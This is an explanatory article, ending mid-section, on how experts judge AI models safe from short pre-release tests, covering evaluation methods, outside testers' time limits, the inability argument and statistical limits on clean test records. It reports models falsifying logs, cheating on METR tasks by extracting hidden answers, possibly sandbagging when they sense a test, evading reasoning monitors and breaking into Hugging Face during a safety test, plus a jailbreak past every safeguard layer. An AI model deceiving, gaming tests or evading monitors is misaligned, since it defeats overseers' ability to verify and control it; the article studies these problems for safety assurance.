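# Expert assurance of AI safety from short-term test evidence

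## How an AI system is declared safe before release

Expert assurance of AI safety is a stated, reasoned judgement by experts, based on a limited set of tests, that an AI system is safe enough to release for a given use. A developer such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude) tests a new model, usually lets a few outside organisations test it too, and then publishes what the tests found and why it is releasing the model. The tests last days or weeks, and when the experts have to decide, there is no long record yet of how the system behaves among real users or how it affects people.

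Researchers disagree about how far to trust such a judgement. Some think short tests and expert judgement are enough for a release decision, while others reply that so few trials cannot statistically support strong claims. Others trust written safety arguments, and some think only data from use can show whether a system is safe.

### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main methods plainly. It dates from the first years of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models before and after release.

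Capability tests check whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all. In the cheapest version, testers give the model a long set of questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by subject experts. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the questions included 350 on troubleshooting virology experiments and 108 on fixing faulty laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model scored above the median expert on the virology questions and below the median expert on the protocols. Both sets test much the same ability, giving practical help with laboratory work, so somebody has to decide what the two results mean together. Agent tests go further by giving the model tools and a multi-step task. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer.

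A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, extra training on the type of task being tested, added software tools, or a version of the model without its trained refusals. AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a determined user might, and OpenAI treats its own capability scores as a lower bound.

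Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, ran 26 such evaluations on GPT-5. One put the model under pressure to falsify a log. It did so 3.4% of the time when given a mild goal (keep the aircraft in service), and 20.7% of the time when the prompt made that goal its only measure of success. Across all 26 evaluations, GPT-5 acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

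Red-teaming is less scripted. Testers try to make a system behave harmfully, often with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on this for GPT-5. One group of 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days and submitted 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of them contained something practically useful for making a bioweapon, and that its monitoring software would have blocked all three.

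Uplift studies test whether a model helps people do harm. Researchers give one group the AI system and another group only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well each does on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. These studies come closest to answering the question a government cares about, but they are slow and hard to design, and AISI considers it impractical to run them for every area of concern.

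AISI sorts its evaluations into tiers by effort. Light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Standard testing, with manual elicitation and some red-teaming, takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. AISI wanted the light tests to trigger the heavier ones, but admitted that nobody yet knew how well lower-tier results predict higher-tier ones. It also thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

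### From scores to a decision

OpenAI judges test scores against levels of dangerous capability that its written rules, the Preparedness Framework, set in advance. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5's laboratory scores were mixed, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that description but judged it close to doing so. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating it as High as a precaution, and OpenAI did. The company then added safeguards, including refusal training, automated monitoring of all traffic and bans for users who keep probing. The same group reviewed an internal Safeguards Report and found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That finding is the assurance of safety, and the public got a summary of it in the system card, the developer's published report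 of a model's tests and of the release decision.

The same process can move quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. OpenAI explained before the release that one way for a model to reach Critical, the level above High, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company released Astra less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

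An alarming test result need not stop a release, but it changes the argument the developer has to make. If the model scores below a threshold, the developer can argue that it is unable to do the dangerous thing (the inability argument). If it scores above the threshold, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold, which is a claim about future attackers as much as about the model.

Sometimes the tests produce no usable score, and evaluators have to rely almost entirely on judgement. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure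 gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR called none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, basing this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test provided little evidence for it.

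Readers of a system card often cannot tell how well the tests support its safety claims. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports against STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

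### One model, by date

GPT-5's evaluation shows the process near its best. METR received its first checkpoint (a saved version of a model, not necessarily the final one) on July 10, 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack list that an AI model compiled and its author, miclchen, spot-checked, gives that date. Over the next three weeks, METR ran its software tasks and estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. It also used a smaller model to scan the written reasoning from 789 test runs for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no clear evidence of it. Staff who read the reasoning themselves found passages in which GPT-5 worked out that it was in a test.

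METR also had OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not trained the model in ways that would teach it to hide its reasoning. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that those answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than for past models.

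METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. Lucas Sato mentioned an interim report of that date while answering questions on the forum LessWrong about METR's evaluation. METR tentatively judged it unlikely that GPT-5 would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead them about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. It expected these judgments to hold after one further modest improvement to the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7.

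METR noted that the three risks it assessed apply to use inside the company and to theft of the model, so if it had found a serious problem, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. AISI, another outside tester, built a jailbreak that got past every layer of OpenAI's protections, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone building that jailbreak would have set off many warnings along the way and eventually lost their account.

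### How long outside testers get

Developers and evaluators publish testing windows only occasionally, and those may not be typical. The figures below for GPT-4.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from system cards quoted by miclchen. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed the figure for GPT-6 Astra, as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

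| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI (AISI's American counterpart) | "a one-week window" | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | length not stated; no formal assessment | miclchen |
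| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (5 agreed) | NPR |

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. SecureBio narrowed its work on Astra to fit the days it had. OpenAI does not say how many days AISI spent testing Astra, but the card includes AISI's remark that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis.

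The usual standard for testing time comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter guides developers on complying with the EU's AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. One of the chapter's appendices, as miclchen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted for their own work, the same period is often necessary for substantially novel systems.

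METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, which happened to be the day the European Commission published the Code. That left exactly 20 business days before release, counting July 10, though METR's evaluation took only three of those four weeks. Every other evaluation in the table had far less time. SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time for a model that OpenAI described as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. On AISI's own scale, three working days is enough for the light automated tests and little more, unless the institute has become much faster since it drew up the scale.

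In July 2026 testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap, so they could not run large evaluations even in the time they had. Testing was also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where he said the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

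Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traced most of this to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, which also raises a separate problem for their independence. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, wants outside testing to happen earlier, during training, because a capable and badly behaved model could do harm inside the company before any release. In a recent example of a model misbehaving before release, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

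### Three gaps between test and claim

More days and better access would help, but three distances between what the tests observe and what an assurance asserts would remain.

Pre-release tests include too few trials to reveal rare failures. Apollo's tests of GPT-5 used about 4,600 samples. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would very probably not appear in them, but a service handling a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. Microsoft's red team used automation to run nearly a million adversarial conversations with GPT-5, but spread them over 18 areas of harm, or roughly 55,000 per area if split evenly. Human experts run far fewer trials; in AISI's red-teaming, testers usually try each scenario once.

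Test conditions can differ from real use. Apollo designs its scenarios to provoke deception, so OpenAI warned against reading the 4% figure as a rate for ordinary traffic. A separate estimate for ordinary traffic came from scanning the model's reasoning in conversations chosen to resemble real ones, which flagged 2.1% of responses. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. Outside testers may also work on a checkpoint that differs from the model customers get, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the Astra card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

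Some harms take longer to develop than a pre-release test lasts. OpenAI expected that anyone using GPT-5 to cause severe biological harm would need weeks or months of persistent probing. The biologists who attacked the model had ten days, and FAR.AI, another outside team, had one week. A slow attack gives OpenAI more time to notice and ban the attacker, which is part of its case for release, but it can learn how well its monitoring works against real attackers only after release. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is even harder to catch in advance, because it may build up over months of conversation with one person. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that this was particularly challenging to measure, and at release it was still asking clinicians for feedback on its definitions of a concerning interaction.

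## The case for deciding on short tests and expert judgement

Defenders of current practice think a release decision needs only a narrow finding, that the model cannot do a particular dangerous thing or cannot do it well enough to matter. They can therefore accept that short tests miss rare failures, differ from real use and end before slow harms can appear. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, described the reasoning in January 2025 for Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. He said developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify release. On this reasoning, a model that does badly on a biology quiz probably won't be much help with a bioweapon.

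### The inability argument

Two critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote out most of the steps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers test existing models and how they try to anticipate future ones. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Name the harm. For example, someone with little training makes a biological weapon.
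2. Name an ability that the harm requires. A novice's experiments will go wrong, so a model that is to help has to be good at troubleshooting them.
3. Test for that ability, with strong elicitation. Testers usually set a stand-in task, such as correcting a faulty laboratory protocol.
4. Find the ability absent by a margin. The score has to be low enough that better prompting or a little more training would not close the gap.
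5. Treat the finding as good until the next test, which has to come before the model or its successor has improved by more than the margin.

If causing the harm requires the ability that the stand-in task tests, a model that fails the task cannot cause the harm. This doesn't follow if there is another way to cause the harm without that ability. Passing the task proves much less, since a model might correct protocols well and still be useless to an attacker.

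The margin extends the same idea over time. Testers look for a precursor, a milder or partial form of the dangerous ability, which they expect to appear first. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), discusses the distance between precursor and danger as a "safety buffer" and finds the idea in the first safety policies of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR relied on such a buffer when it expected its GPT-5 findings to hold after one further modest improvement. Developers usually mark the danger point with a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High or Critical, at which stricter safeguards apply. Written safety cases can make the same argument more formally.

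For misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker would, not find its true limit. A developer can give them advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, provided that attackers cannot steal the model and that testers are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. They doubt that testers could outdo a well-funded state. They are more pessimistic about a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because it might use abilities that no human tester knew how to bring out.

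### Why not wait for better evidence

The claim that a model cannot do certain harms covers only that model and the harms named, and it lapses when the next model arrives. It also needs fewer trials than a claim about good behaviour. A model that could do harm but rarely does may appear safe in a few thousand conversations, whereas a model that cannot write a working cyberattack will fail at it in nearly every conversation, including untested ones.

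Long-term data from use exist only if somebody uses the model, so a developer who demanded them before any release would never release anything. Some decisions also come up well before the public gets access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post by OpenAI (2026), describes safety reviews at each stage as a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then to outside customers.

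Developers also replace their models within months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol is dated July 9, 2026. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the latter as OpenAI's new frontier model. A six-month study of GPT-5.6 Sol that began in July would still have been collecting data after OpenAI had replaced its flagship twice.

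Delay has downsides too. While a developer holds a model back, scientists and programmers work with weaker tools, and people who defend computer networks lose a chance to find flaws before attackers do. Extra caution at release can also make a model less useful. Anthropic expected the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests. OpenAI accepts that its newer safety requirements slow its releases. These downsides are hard to measure, and the companies best placed to estimate them earn money from releasing models.

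### When the tests no longer discriminate

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails, and developers are running out of such tests. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024. By that September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. A score like that removes the evidence of inability without showing that the model is dangerous, so experts have to decide what it means.

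The same happened in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after that data ended. It also had experts test Astra against well-defended targets. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and that it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results left little room for argument because Astra had demonstrated the abilities. Experts must rely much more on judgement to conclude that a model lacks an ability.

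Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, is a case of the harder kind. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in practice replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mostly based on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below CB-2 three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying.

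The decision about Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, which rested largely on people's impressions. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and found that most of Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.1 depended on red-teaming exercises in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. These are sensible things to look for in a substitute for a rare expert, and it is difficult to see how an automated test could score them. But if the experts were wrong about Mythos 5.1, the comparison repeats their mistake for Opus 5.5.

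The wording of the threshold also matters. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, changed the definition of the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer text requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new version seems to set a higher bar. In June 2026 the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and still placed it below CB-2. The model might have met the threshold under the older wording.

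OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol together and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but it rated only Astra High in self-improvement (*OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, EconoTimes, 2026). The blogger thezvi, who reviews system cards at length, lists five self-improvement tests, including finding out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed, writing fast code for an OpenAI chip, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. He thought the tests provided too little evidence for a good picture by themselves, but were good enough when combined with what staff had learned from using the model. He also noted that the two models were very close on a composite index of capability, despite substantial differences on several other tests.

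Outside evaluators disagreed about the new Astra's biological abilities. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. OpenAI kept the model's rating at High and said it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold.

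METR's June judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol went furthest beyond its own measurements. METR said none of its time-horizon figures were robust, so it relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-run trend to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed Sol below High in self-improvement. The two conclusions are consistent but not independent, because METR used OpenAI's scores.

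Anthropic and METR each compared a hard-to-measure model with earlier models and inferred that it had not improved enough to cross the threshold. This inference is reasonable if abilities grow fairly smoothly. The same reasoning also weakens one argument against waiting for long-term data. If a judgement about Mythos 5.1 can carry over to Opus 5.5 because the models are alike, then we could learn something about this year's models from records of how people used last year's.

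Some critics think Anthropic already relies too much on judgement. In July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that it was "going on vibes". That is a little harsh. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic also looked at whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development, and found that it had not. This is better evidence than a saturated benchmark, but it comes from use inside the company, so a short test could not provide it.

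Harder tests can delay the point at which strong models all score near the top. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a suite built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra left most of the challenges unsolved, so the suite can still tell strong models apart, though it is unclear how long that will last.

### Whether the assumptions have held

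Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state the assumptions behind an inability argument, justify them, and let outside experts review the justification. For the argument to give useful warning, precursor abilities have to appear before dangerous ones, testers have to find them, and there has to be enough time to react. In 2024 they thought nobody could robustly justify assuming that precursors would appear first or that there would be enough time. They thought it might be possible to justify assuming that testers would find the precursors when the risk is misuse, but saw no clear way to do so when the risk is models acting on their own.

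So far, models have reached the lower thresholds that developers set before the higher ones. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity before Astra reached Critical, and Anthropic's models have reached CB-1 but, according to Anthropic, not CB-2. This is only modest support, because the lower level usually describes an easier version of the same thing, and it would be strange for a model to reach the higher one first. The pattern also provides little evidence about dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to list.

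It is more doubtful whether testers find the capabilities a model has. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have reported a comfortable safety margin.

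A model might also hide an ability on purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers results up to 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence yet of models attempting this unprompted. By November 2026, thezvi suspected that GPT-6.2 Astra was holding back on biology tests because it sensed that it was being tested. That is his best guess at why the evaluators' results conflict, but there are simpler explanations, such as differences between the tests.

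The time to react to new capabilities has become very short. In AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack, Zero Energy, a model must take over a small company network that has stronger controls than earlier versions and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks after the date on Sol's system card, completed all 11 uninterrupted runs, and that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. A setup error had given the models more internal access than AISI intended. An all-or-nothing task can also make steady progress look sudden, and on FrontierCyber the score rose less sharply over the same step, from 15% to 38%. Still, a finding in July that models could not complete Zero Energy would have been out of date by September.

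OpenAI did have time to react before it released Astra. After announcing on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability, it paused work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also announced a two-week pause in part of its training while it secured its research systems. But a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed in July. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that training and internal use could be dangerous. Anthropic has since become less confident too, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

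So the argument best supports the fairly narrow claim that, until the next model arrives, the current one will not give much help to outside attackers who are less skilled than the testers. It gives much less assurance about what a model might do on its own inside the company that built it.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

Developers have a good reply to much of this. If they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they treat it as having crossed. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards, so the company released the model with those safeguards in place. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 in biology and with Astra in cybersecurity, and for Astra further testing confirmed the suspicion within a month. Under this rule, an unclear result leads to safeguards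 that may prove unnecessary, which is usually a much less serious mistake than missing a real danger.

The rule helps only when the testers know they are unsure. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have made them wrongly confident, so they would have taken no precautions.

It is also unclear how much doubt should trigger it. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, yet kept the model below the threshold. Since February 2026 its policy has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online digest of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Keeping the model below the threshold may have made less difference than it seems to, because Anthropic released both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already built for Fable 5.

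Safeguards can also weaken as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level in self-improvement. One danger the company describes is that such a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, in ways that look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring to catch such behavior, but it also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

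## The statistical case against strong claims from short tests

Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer has to argue that harmful failures will be rare. That is a claim about a failure rate, the probability of a harmful failure per use, hour or mile. Arithmetic limits what a run of tests without failures can show about this rate. Better experts can't remove that limit, though they may have other evidence to add.

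### The rule of three

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The testers want the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time, so they solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

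*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that translates plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language. The software succeeded in all 604 test cases, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.5%, whether calculated exactly or approximated as 3/604.

Suppose testers hold 100,000 conversations with a chatbot and find nothing harmful. The failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 failures daily. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes. Its second and third rows use the sizes of two GPT-5 tests (Apollo's evaluations and the Microsoft red team's conversations per area of harm), as if neither had found a failure.

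| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 4,600 | about 1 in 1,500 | about 65,000 |
| 55,000 | about 1 in 18,000 | about 5,500 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower, but the clean record can't show that it is. A model that would fail 300 times a day has about a 74% chance of getting through 100,000 test conversations without a failure, so a clean result does little to distinguish it from a model that never fails. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need as many clean conversations as the service handles in three days.

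The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this step because models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish, but 14.1% of its outputs were labelled as not refusing.

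Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, thinks critics have overstated this case and that clean results are good evidence about common failures. Passing 299 prompts without a failure is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. Clean results are weaker evidence about rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails once in 2,000, so passing hardly helps to distinguish them.

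Kaur's other point explains why the inability argument can rely on far fewer trials. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe model would respond to the test. If an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. Matching that with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers when testing for a failure that happens once in 1,000 prompts. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and testers rarely know the corresponding figures for their own attacks.

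A reader needs the number of trials to compute any bound, and developers don't always give it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined a selected zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries each. A reader can't put either number directly into the rule of three. A "0%" with no denominator is worse, because it might be a small number rounded down. The selection favoured results near zero, so it doesn't show how common this kind of reporting is.

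### Even odds after a clean record

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what we should expect from software after a test without failures. They were considering the computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants. They assumed that software fails at random at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt).

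Imagine an observer who begins close to ignorance and treats every value of λ as equally likely. The software then runs for t₀ hours without failing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the observer should now weight each λ by e^(−λt₀), the probability that software with that rate would have survived the test. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over those weights gives

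t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period is as long as the failure-free period already observed (t = t₀), the probability that it will also be failure-free is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

In the chatbot example, 100,000 conversations without a harmful failure give roughly even odds that the next 100,000 will also have none, and those would arrive in under a minute and a half. The chance of getting through the whole first day without a harmful failure would be about 1 in 1,000. These figures show how little the test contributes by itself. They assume more ignorance than anyone would have about a model they had spent months building, and Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their starting point was rather unrealistic.

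They then considered an observer who has real prior beliefs and wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One set of prior beliefs that allows this conclusion already gave the software a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test added only about four percentage points.

A good track record supports only a modest claim about the next release. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten safe releases there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is not safe. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software. Anthropic's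 decision on Claude Opus 5.5 faces the same difficulty because it relied on the model's resemblance to Mythos 5.1.

Fixing the failures that tests reveal gives diminishing returns, since the common faults tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again. This is a problem for AI developers, who often patch a model or its safeguards between outside testing and release.

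In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer directly. The computer was allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also tried models that predict how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. For one program, finding just the last bug that programmers had to remove would have taken about 340,000 years.

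Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. A system that gets one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Chatbots have some of this advantage, because a tester can run thousands of short conversations at once. Their testing is more often limited by the cost of running and marking the conversations than by calendar time. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. The exception doesn't help with an agent that works for days on one task, or with harm that builds up over months.

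It would also be unfair to hold every chatbot to a one-in-a-billion standard meant for flight computers, which is far stricter than anyone needs for most failures. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a figure. At the time, UK nuclear guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. Account bans and access limits could play a similar role for AI, but the developer would then need evidence that they work too.

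### What expert belief can add

If tests alone support so little, an expert might also rely on knowledge of how the system works. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues asked what failure probability somebody else should use in a safety calculation when an expert says, "I am 99% sure that this system fails at most once in 1,000 demands."

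Write y for the claimed limit and x for the doubt, so that the expert is 1 − x sure that the failure probability is at most y. The statement leaves the rest of the expert's beliefs open. In the worst case, all the confidence sits exactly at y, and all the doubt sits on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

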